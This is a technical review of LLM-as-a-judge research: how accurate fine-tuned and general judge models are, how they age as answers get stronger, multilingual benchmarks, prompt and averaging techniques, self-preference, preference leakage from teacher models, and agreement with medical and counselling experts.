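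The refresh advantage, which averages 4.1 points, is better evidence of ageing because it compares two judges on the same answers. Stronger answers are a shift in the data because a judge learns which signs separate right from wrong in the answers it trains on. A weak model's wrong solution may contain an obvious arithmetic slip, while a stronger model may calculate correctly but overlook a condition in the problem. A judge that has mostly learned to look for slips will miss the overlooked condition. Singh and colleagues didn't classify the mistakes, so this explanation is untested.

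A judge trained on weak answers is still far better at judging strong ones than an untrained judge. Mistral Small 24B, trained with both methods on weak answers, scored 65.2% on strong answers, up from 38.0% before training. The shift to stronger answers also mattered less on MMLU-Pro, where no judge lost more than 1.8 points and retraining gained between 1.3 and 4.4 points.

### Unseen questions and continual training

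The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on. The largest model's accuracy was about 10 points lower on new questions, although its base model was equally accurate on both sets. It had probably memorised solutions to the training problems, which doesn't help it judge answers to new ones. SFT produced the least accurate judges on average, but had the smallest drop for two of the three base models. Training on the questions helps a developer who reuses a fixed set, but results on familiar questions overstate how accurate the judge will be for anyone else.

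Training a new judge from scratch every time better models appear is expensive. Singh and colleagues therefore tried continual training, taking the DPO judges trained on weak mathematics answers and training them further on strong ones. They report that this removed most of the benefit of retraining from scratch for the two Mistral models, but their accuracy figures don't support that.

| Accuracy on strong answers | Old judge | Continual training | New judge from scratch |
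|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continual training closed about half of the gap for Llama and almost none of it for the two Mistral models. It narrowed the difference between accuracy on weak and strong answers for all three, but for the Mistral models mainly because they got worse on weak answers. The comparison is also uneven, since the new judges were trained on the strong answers for three passes and the updated judges for one, and more passes might have helped.

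### PRIMEAPE: seven languages and five criteria

A judge may also have to assess answers in languages that were rare in its training data. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) released a test in November 2026 that covers English, French, Spanish, Norwegian, Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. They chose 125 English instructions and translated 20 of them by hand into each of the other languages. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of answers for each. Annotators rejected 245 pairs as unsuitable, leaving 2,205.

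Fifteen annotators with native or near-native command of the languages compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion they chose an answer or a tie and wrote a reason. The project's lead reviewed the work in English, French and Spanish, and the annotators reviewed one another's work in the other languages. The annotators were careful lay raters rather than subject experts, and the guidelines required them to reject anything that needed specialist knowledge. Only one person labelled each pair before the review, so the rate of agreement between annotators is unknown.

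The main measure is macro-F1. For each possible verdict (first answer, second answer or tie), let P be the share of the judge's uses of it that match the human label, and R the share of the human uses that the judge finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three verdicts. This stops a judge from scoring well by always giving the most common one. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

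| Judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Usable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 68.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.5 | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3 | 61.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.8 | 46.6% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 31.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 27.8% | 74.3% |
| Always the most common human label | 28.3 | 66.0% | – |

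All twelve judges in PRIMEAPE are general models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't rank fine-tuned judges against general ones. The small Qwen and Llama models, which are typical starting points for fine-tuning, came close to the bottom, partly because they failed to give a usable verdict about a quarter of the time. Judge training usually corrects this failure.

Some fine-tuned judges are multilingual, including M-Prometheus, a relative of Prometheus that the translation company Unbabel released in 2025. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell how well an answer follows instructions, includes the 14-billion-parameter version of M-Prometheus. Comparing M-Prometheus and mR3 with their base models on PRIMEAPE's pairs would show whether multilingual judge training helps with single criteria.

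Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than always giving the most common label. The judges chose a winner too often, especially on safety, where annotators called 94.6% of the pairs a tie. The judges agreed with annotators most in Hindi, with a median macro-F1 of 56.2 compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages. On naturalness, though, annotators declared a tie in 95.1% of the French pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi ones, even though both sets come from the same 20 instructions and the same five models. Such a large gap probably reflects the annotators' habits more than the languages, so the higher agreement in Hindi doesn't show that the judges understand it best. Mikhailov and colleagues also warn against attributing the differences to language alone.

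The judges' written reasons were little help in catching errors because they consistently supported the wrong choice. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, people who read only its reasons could work out the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2% of the time. Combining judges didn't help either, because they made many of the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another (kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28), and their majority vote scored slightly below Gemini alone.

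### Better prompts and repeated scores

Before training a judge, a developer can try to get better judgments from a general model. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested several ways to do this on RewardBench 2. Malik et al. (2026), in *RewardBench 2*, built this test from new human prompts to replace the original RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on the original as close to their ceiling. In the version that Lail and Markham used, the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and is correct if it gives the best answer the highest score. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

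Two methods worked well:

1. Adding one sentence about what matters for the type of task. For mathematics, the sentence tells the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.
2. Scoring each answer eight times and taking the average. If the scores vary independently with standard deviation s, their average varies by only s/√8, or about a third as much.

Costs in the table are relative to a single score per answer from GPT-5.4.

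| Judge | Scores per answer | Added sentence | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Lail and Markham's headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 with both methods and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with neither. For GPT-5.4 alone, the two methods added 11.9 points at 5.3 times the cost. Three scores per answer gave about 70% of the benefit of eight, so three could be enough for most users.

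Much of the gain from averaging comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham count every tie for first place as an error, and GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the items with one score but on 4.5% with eight. If every tie were between the best answer and one other, and each tie earned half a point, GPT-5.4 would reach 81.9% accuracy with one score and 83.8% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. That is an extreme case, because some ties won't include the best answer, but a user who picked at random between tied answers would still get part of the improvement without averaging.

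Showing the judge a scored example added nothing once it scored each answer eight times. Sending uncertain cases to a larger model, as CascadedEval did, wasn't worth the money either, because variation in the small model's scores was only a weak sign of error. Lail and Markham turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning throughout, so they can't say how much averaging would help a judge that reasons first. They didn't test any fine-tuned judges.

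### Which judges lead on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench?

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) compared a strong fine-tuned judge with general models. The fine-tuned judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, gives each answer a number and writes no text. It scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 76.4% on JudgeBench, while Qwen3-32B, a larger general model, scored 73.2% and 61.5%. However, Nandakishore limited Qwen3-32B's output to 64 tokens, which left it almost no room to work through a problem before choosing.

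Skywork's 87.6% on RewardBench 2 is the highest of these results, but it is only 1.8 points above Claude Haiku 4.5 with Lail and Markham's two methods. Sampling error alone could produce that difference. Nandakishore also gave partial credit for ties, while Lail and Markham gave none, so Haiku would probably score higher under Nandakishore's rule. Neither study tested a leading general model from the second half of 2026. A small fine-tuned judge can still compete on this test, but these results don't show that it leads.

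The evidence for general judges is stronger on JudgeBench. In March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* still reported that GPT-4o and the best reward models score about 64%. GPT-5 had already scored 84.9% in Salesforce's FARE experiments, under a stricter rule that counts a verdict only if it is right with the two answers in either order. That is well above Skywork's 76.4%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a newer fine-tuned judge with 26 billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 4. But its developers used a smaller subset of JudgeBench and compared it with a larger fine-tuned judge, not a general one, so their test doesn't show whether it is better than GPT-5.

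Claims that new fine-tuned judges beat the leading general models are often based on comparisons with old models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, report that their judge averages 81.1% on the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. The newest of their three general judges dates from August 2024, although the work appeared in November 2026. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same three. Chen and colleagues also say their judge surpasses all open reward models, but Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which they left out of their main comparison, scored 97.6% and 92.3% on the same two tests in Nandakishore's study.

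### When fine-tuning is still worth it

Price favours fine-tuning only when the number of judgments is very large. Mikhailov and colleagues paid about $660 for 396,900 calls to their twelve judges, or about a sixth of a cent per call. If a fine-tuned judge costs F dollars to make and f dollars per judgment to run, and a general judge costs g dollars per judgment, the fine-tuned judge becomes cheaper after

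N = F / (g − f)

judgments. GPT-4's labels for JudgeLM cost about $4,000. At a sixth of a cent per general judgment, a judge with that initial cost would need about 2.4 million judgments to pay for itself, even if running it were free. Few evaluations are that large, but a judge that supplies rewards during training can reach this number quickly. Scoring eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, three times over, takes 2.4 million judgments.

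The calculation also assumes that the fine-tuned judge is good enough and cheap to run. Training helps when the hardware can run only a small model. In *RM-OPD* (2026), the general model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.3% over 16 test sets, while RM-R1, a judge trained from it, averaged 71.2%. But some fine-tuned judges are large. NVIDIA (2026) released one with 550 billion parameters, which needs 16 H100 processors or equivalent hardware, and used it to supply rewards when training Nemotron 3 Ultra.

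Running a judge on one's own computers helps keep data private, and it no longer requires fine-tuning. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared general judges on a task about the accuracy of answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was right 98.0% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which is available only through a company's servers, was right 97.1% of the time. A hospital with enough computing power could use the open model without sending out any records. If the hospital has only one ordinary workstation, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge may be the better choice. Nandakishore ran Skywork's judge on a single Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

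Open general models can be kept at a fixed version, as fine-tuned ones can. Nandakishore recorded the exact version of every model that ran locally. A fixed judge can still become inaccurate, so a developer who relies on one should regularly collect answers from current models, have people label a sample, and check whether the judge still agrees with their labels.

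## What a judge inherits from its teacher model

Fresh human labels can also expose faults that come from the teacher model. If a teacher often overlooks wrong dates when marking history answers, a small judge trained on those marks may copy the error. The judge may also prefer answers that sound like the teacher's own, even when they are no better than others. Or it may never learn the teacher's standard and pass almost everything. More accurate labels address copied errors, a second teacher addresses favouritism, and more practice with bad answers helps a judge that passes almost everything.

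### Do judges copy their teacher's errors?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, warns that a judge trained on one teacher's judgments inherits the teacher's position bias and its biases toward long answers and the teacher's own outputs. There are few measurements to support this. Researchers could test it directly by training the same small model twice, once with the teacher and once without, and counting how many of the teacher's mistakes each version repeats.

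*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares student models trained with and without a teacher in particle physics, where they classify the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the student trained with the teacher repeated more of its mistakes than the student trained alone. Learning from the teacher prevented many errors in cases the teacher got right, but students trained alone did better in cases it got wrong. The taught students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than verdicts alone, so judges trained on verdicts may copy their teacher less.

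A language-model judge's biases can differ from its teacher's, though the available comparisons don't measure how often the two make the same mistakes. JudgeLM-33B, which was trained on examples with the answer order swapped, was less sensitive to that order than its teacher, GPT-4. On LLMBar's misleading Neighbor pairs, three judges taught by GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4, so copying their teacher can't fully explain their preference for polished answers.

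### Self-preference in recent models

A teacher model can pass on a preference for its own outputs only if it has one. Such a preference is hard to measure, because a model may rank its own answer first simply because that answer is the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families doesn't separate preference from answer quality. The solution is to compare different judges' support for the same answer.

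Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the team calculated

D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

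If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, D is 2. D averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62.

The models' preference for their own answers persisted when the team removed the grading criteria, and naming the models reduced it by only 0.09 places. The preference therefore doesn't depend on telling the models which answer is theirs. A model that ranks thorough answers highly, for example, will tend to write them too. The study compared the models' rankings with those of other models rather than doctors, so it doesn't show whose ranking was more accurate.

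Mikhailov and colleagues had human labels for comparison in their multilingual test. In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and answering model, the judge favoured related outputs by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. But the preference didn't reliably follow model family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, from the same company, by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

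*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no self-preference. After controlling for difficulty and human-rated quality, it found that judges from three model families shifted their own family's scores by at most 0.035 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Self-preference is common in 2026 models, but a developer can't assume that a particular teacher has it.

### Preference leakage

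A judge may also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. It can arise when the model that writes training data for a student is related to the model that later judges the student. They define three kinds of relationship:

- The same model does both jobs, as when GPT-4o writes the training answers and then judges the student.
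- One model learned from the other, either by further training or by training on its outputs.
- The two belong to the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers to new questions. They used two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and chose versions without earlier instruction tuning because that tuning might have exposed them to other models' outputs.

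Write W(s, j) for the share of comparisons that the student of model s wins when model j is the judge. For two large models a and b, the leakage score is

score = ½ × {[W(a,a) − M(a)] / M(a) + [W(b,b) − M(b)] / M(b)}

M(a) is the average of W(a,a) and W(a,b), the win rates of a's student under the two judges, and M(b) is the same for b's student. In one test, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini did, an average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. When its own teacher judged, GPT-4o's student had a win rate 19.9% higher than its average, in relative terms, and Gemini's student had one 16.9% higher. The score is the average of these two increases, 18.4%.

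When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is the gap between the two judges. Here that gap is 55.1 − 36.8, or 18.3 points. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't cause the gap. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased, or whether both are.

The table gives the scores on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

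| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage exists in most pairs, but every large score in this table involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama hardly differed in how they judged each other's students. Compared with three human judges on 100 of the questions, Gemini also favoured its own student most. The main result could therefore come largely from Gemini's distinctive preferences.

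The strength of the relationship mattered too. The team measured this with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, averaging over both question sets.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo judges) | 8.9% |
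| Same family, older series (GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model was trained on a large model's answers and then wrote the data for another Mistral model. The large model's style remained almost unchanged after this extra step, and a shared brand name had much less effect.

### What carries the preference

The training method had a large effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the large models' answers gave the 23.6% above. With DPO, which trains on a better and a worse answer, the score was 5.2%. Putting four of the large model's answers in the prompt without training gave −2.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs reduces memorisation. The DPO score may also be lower because the student imitated far less of the large model's text. In that experiment, the student had already learned to follow instructions from human-written data,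 and the large model only chose between two answers. Running DPO on pairs in which the large model wrote the better answer would separate the two explanations.

The team also replaced part of the large model's data with human writing or text from other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples. The score rose with the large model's share, and they found no level below which leakage disappeared. The smallest students they tried, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest scores in their model families. Li and colleagues think small models mostly pick up features that recur often, such as formatting.

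The judges seemed unable to identify their own students' answers, and were right only 30% to 53% of the time when asked whether an answer came from their student. The answers did contain recognisable traces, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was 82.4% accurate. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the preference score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost the same effect. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Surface features therefore account for part of the preference, but much of it remained after rewriting.

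Asking the judge to be impartial didn't help. In a separate test with human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Correcting the verdicts with a sample of similar, already labelled cases reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

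*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a small study from October 2026, found no leakage in two models trained on feedback that Claude wrote for dental hygiene students. If Claude favoured its own influence, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training data grew. None of the seven measures showed this rise for both models. But even the smallest training set was entirely Claude's text, so both models may have picked up its style from the start. Varying the share of Claude's text, using Li and colleagues' method, would be a better test.

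### When the student is the judge

In *Preference Leakage*, the student writes answers and a large model judges them. A fine-tuned judge instead learns from the teacher's verdicts and critiques, then judges other models' answers. Li and colleagues' definitions cover this case, since a judge trained on GPT-4's outputs has learned from GPT-4, but their experiments tested only cases where the model that wrote the training data had learned from the judge.

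A teacher model sometimes grades what its student writes. In the CritiqueLLM experiments, GPT-4 helped compare critiques by judges that had learned from GPT-4's own critiques, and a GPT model graded the explanations of AesExpert, which had been trained partly on GPT-4's text. Such grades may be too high, so people or an unrelated model should check them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the fine-tuned judges themselves. They had different teachers judge the same answer pairs from Auto-J's training data, then trained Mistral-7B on each teacher's verdicts and written feedback. To measure favouritism, they used part of OffsetBias in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer in every pair, making it deliberately bad, for instance by going off topic, and other models had written the better one. The table gives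 accuracy on this test and on two sets of ordinary human preferences.

| Mistral-7B judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | OffsetBias, worse answer by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 56.5% | 36.0% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Taught by GPT-4, corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 60.8% | 37.3% |

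The judge taught by GPT-4 did well on ordinary pairs but chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answer 82% of the time. This is the best evidence that a fine-tuned judge can learn to favour its teacher's writing. It doesn't show that the judge copied GPT-4's errors, because Liu and colleagues don't report GPT-4's own accuracy on this test. GPT-4 may well recognise off-topic answers, in which case the judge learned its preferences without learning to identify the answers it would reject.

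To find out whether the judges picked up the preference from the verdicts or from the written feedback, Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict, so that the two judges differed only in the feedback they learned from. The gap between the judges on OffsetBias shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0, and the team concludes that both verdicts and feedback contribute. But when they repeated the experiment with Prometheus 2's comparison data, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3. The feedback clearly matters, but the evidence that the verdicts also contribute is mixed.

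Their remedy, shown in the last row, uses a second model as an assistant. It helps filter out doubtful verdicts, lists serious flaws in both answers, and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to take account of them. This doubled accuracy on OffsetBias. Most of that improvement did not require the full method, since a judge taught by Qwen2.5-7B alone reached 36.0%. The full method was better on some other tests, including RewardBench, where it scored 94.5% against 91.5%.

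### Rubrics and familiar text

If judges reward text that resembles their training data, detailed instructions may have little effect on them. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) examined this with eight datasets of human ratings covering 34 criteria, from fluency to logical correctness. Each model received three prompts. The first asked only how good the text was, the second named a criterion, and the third added a full rubric defining each score.

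They also tried a measure that needs no prompt about quality. Perplexity is how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(L / n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and L is the instruction-tuning loss, calculated on the text given the task. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. Text like the model's training data tends to have low perplexity. The table shows average correlations with human ratings.

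| Model | General prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo the full rubric helped little more than giving it only the name of the criterion. Prometheus 2 was trained specifically to follow rubrics, yet its verdicts with a rubric agreed with people less than its perplexity did. The prompt format may partly explain this, because Prometheus 2 learned from prompts that contained a reference answer, and Murugadoss and colleagues left reference answers out.

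Rubrics did help with less familiar criteria. On one set of stories, rated for qualities such as how well they follow common sense, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the general prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. On step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 0.294 to 0.392. Perplexity did best on the presentation of a text, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for prompting. That average includes a correlation of 1.000 for harmlessness, which probably rests on very few examples because such a perfect match is unlikely in real ratings.

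These results show that people often rate familiar text highly, but showing that judges base their scores on familiarity would require comparing each judge's scores with its own perplexity. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to showing this, in which models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. Someone training a judge can test whether it uses the rubric by changing the criteria while keeping the answers fixed. If the scores barely change, the judge isn't using the rubric.

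### A student that learned to say "pass"

Some judges don't learn enough from their teacher to inherit its standards. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated English test questions for American schools and had a commercial AI evaluator grade them against more than 100 criteria. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 40,000 of the evaluator's verdicts and tested the resulting judge on 3,593 others. The evaluator had given failing verdicts on about 241 of those 3,593 (6.7%).

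The team tried three ways of training. They first used the scores and verdicts alone, then repeated each failed item four times, and finally added the evaluator's full reasoning. In the table, kappa is calculated from the other figures, and "cloze" items are fill-in-the-blank questions.

| Training | Agreement with evaluator | Failed items caught | Correct among items flagged | Kappa | Agreement on cloze items |
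|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: pass every item | 93.3% | 0% | – | 0 | – |
| Verdicts only | 93.4% | 8.3% | 55.6% | 0.13 | 89.6% |
| Failed items repeated | 91.0% | 22.1% | 28.0% | 0.20 | 86.2% |
| Reasoning added | 73.9% | 63.1% | 15.2% | 0.15 | 58.6% |

The first student's agreement of 93.4% is almost worthless, because a judge that passes everything, like the one in the earlier example, would score nearly as high. The student flagged about 36 items, of which about 20 were real failures and 16 were not, so it made only four more correct decisions than a judge that passes everything. It missed the other 221 failures. A quick look wouldn't have exposed the problem, because every output had the right form, with a full set of scores and a verdict.

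The third and last student flagged 1,000 items and caught about 152 failures, but 848 of the flagged items were acceptable to the evaluator. It had become stricter but not much better at telling good items from bad, and its F1 score for detecting failures was 0.25, the same as the second student's. Chen and colleagues note that its prompt told it to look for flaws, which probably made it flag too many items.

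Cloze items were hardest for all three students. Across the three, agreement fell from 89.6% to 58.6% on cloze items and from 96.8% to 89.0% on multiple choice. A multiple-choice question shows all the options, but a cloze question comes with a list of acceptable answers, and the judge has to notice what is missing. If the sentence is "After the climb, the hikers were ___" and the list contains "tired" and "exhausted", the judge must think of "weary" to see that the list is incomplete.

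Chen and colleagues think the failure occurs because language models are generally better at producing text than at drawing exact boundaries. Noisy labels may also contribute. The evaluator changed its verdict on about 4.5% of the 2,778 items it graded more than once. If changes in each direction are equally common and 6.7% of items fail on each run, about a third of the failed items would pass on a second run. Even a perfect copy of the evaluator would therefore have an F1 score of only about 0.67. That is still far above the observed 0.25, so noise can explain only part of the failure.

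The student may also have been too lenient before training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that had not trained on the evaluator's verdicts, caught only 8.3% of the failures in a separate sample. Running Qwen2.5-14B on the same test before fine-tuning would show how much the training changed.

### A student that matched its teacher

Failure isn't inevitable. *SAGE* (2026) describes a judge that LinkedIn uses to grade search results from 0 to 4. OpenAI's o3 was the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter model the student. For searches for people, agreement measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger differences more heavily was:

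| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.83 |
| Student and teacher | 0.81 |
| Teacher and human experts | 0.77 |
| Student and human experts | 0.73 |

LinkedIn's student model costs about a ninetieth as much to run as its teacher. Its training differed from that of the test-item judge in several ways. LinkedIn used 312,000 examples, balanced the grades so that poor results were not rare, and gave the student the same written grading policy as the teacher. It also updated all the model's parameters, whereas Chen and colleagues updated only a small added set. Balancing the grades, updating all the parameters and using a better teacher together raised the student's kappa with experts from 0.543 to 0.735. Any of these differences might have helped the test-item judge, but LinkedIn's task was also easier in one respect, because the judge's input contained everything it needed to assess.

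*SAGE* treats the teacher's agreement with people as an effective upper limit for the student. A student can sometimes exceed it, since training can average out the teacher's random mistakes, and JudgeLM-33B matched human labels better than its teacher, GPT-4, did on PandaLM's test. Errors that the teacher makes consistently are harder to remove this way. LinkedIn's figures could hide some of these errors, because experts reviewed cases where the teacher disagreed with a human label and sometimes changed the label, which brought the human labels closer to the teacher's verdicts. Labels from experts who never saw those verdicts would show how large this effect was.

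## Agreement with human experts in medicine, counselling and scholarly writing

LinkedIn's two experts agreed closely about search results, so its judge had a clear standard to meet. Doctors, counsellors and researchers often disagree about work in their own fields. When a judge disagrees with an expert, either may be wrong, or the question may have no single answer.

### Medicine

Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items. Agreement is highest on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) describes a judge that sorted patients' exchanges with an AI about surgery into four categories. It matched the doctors' reference verdict 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

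In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on a form already validated with human raters. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) with expert raters was 0.818. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for a human.

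Agreement falls as the task calls for more judgment. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting facts, 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Doctors also disagreed with one another on diagnosis and safety, with a macro-F1 of 0.569 to 0.730.

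The best judge also changes from task to task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with doctors on five sets of cases. On one set, Claude agreed with doctors 82% of the time, while doctors agreed with one another 77% of the time. On a set of emergency cases, Claude agreed with doctors 91% of the time, again reaching the level of agreement between doctors. No model did so on all five sets. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, doctors and Gemini both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% using the same rubric.

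### Correct, stable and usable verdicts

De Oliveira and colleagues tested small fine-tuned judges on medical answers without a panel of doctors. Instead, a formula decided which answer in each pair was better by comparing both with a benchmark's solution. In one pair, the answers list details of a hay fever trial. The formula gives one answer 0.26 and the other 0.21 only because the first says "Turbuhaler" (an inhaler) and the second says "Turbuhaler device", a difference few doctors would care about.

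Besides agreement with experts, the study measures how consistent each judge is and how many of its errors were responses with no usable verdict. To measure consistency, the team ran each judge three times on every pair and counted the pairs it got right in some runs but not in others. The table gives averages over five tasks.

| Judge | Correct | Right only in some runs | Unusable responses, as a share of errors |
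|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | 75% | 8% | 2.3% |
| Trained on Claude Opus 4.6's judgments | 79% | 6% | 2.8% |
| The same, then trained by reward | 81% | 5% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 1% | 0% |

More accurate models aren't always more stable. OpenAI's o4-mini was far more accurate than the untrained Llama model, but its results were just as changeable. When the team trained Llama by reward alone, the share of changeable results on clinical-trial extracts fell from 14% to 3%, but accuracy also fell, from 84% to 78%.

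### Counselling

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) examined the same distinction in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. Fifteen counselling experts, eleven of them with at least ten years' experience, rated 18 sessions in Japanese in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. Each session had 8 to 10 expert ratings.

The experts scored overall quality and four skills from motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The skills were partnership, empathy, drawing out the client's reasons for change, and responding to the client's reasons against it. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored every session three times on the same 1-to-5 scale.

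Individual experts agreed poorly, with an ICC of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five measures and 0.03 on the fifth, responding to reasons against change. The simulated clients seldom resisted, so the experts had little evidence about that skill. The experts also hadn't practised using the scale together.

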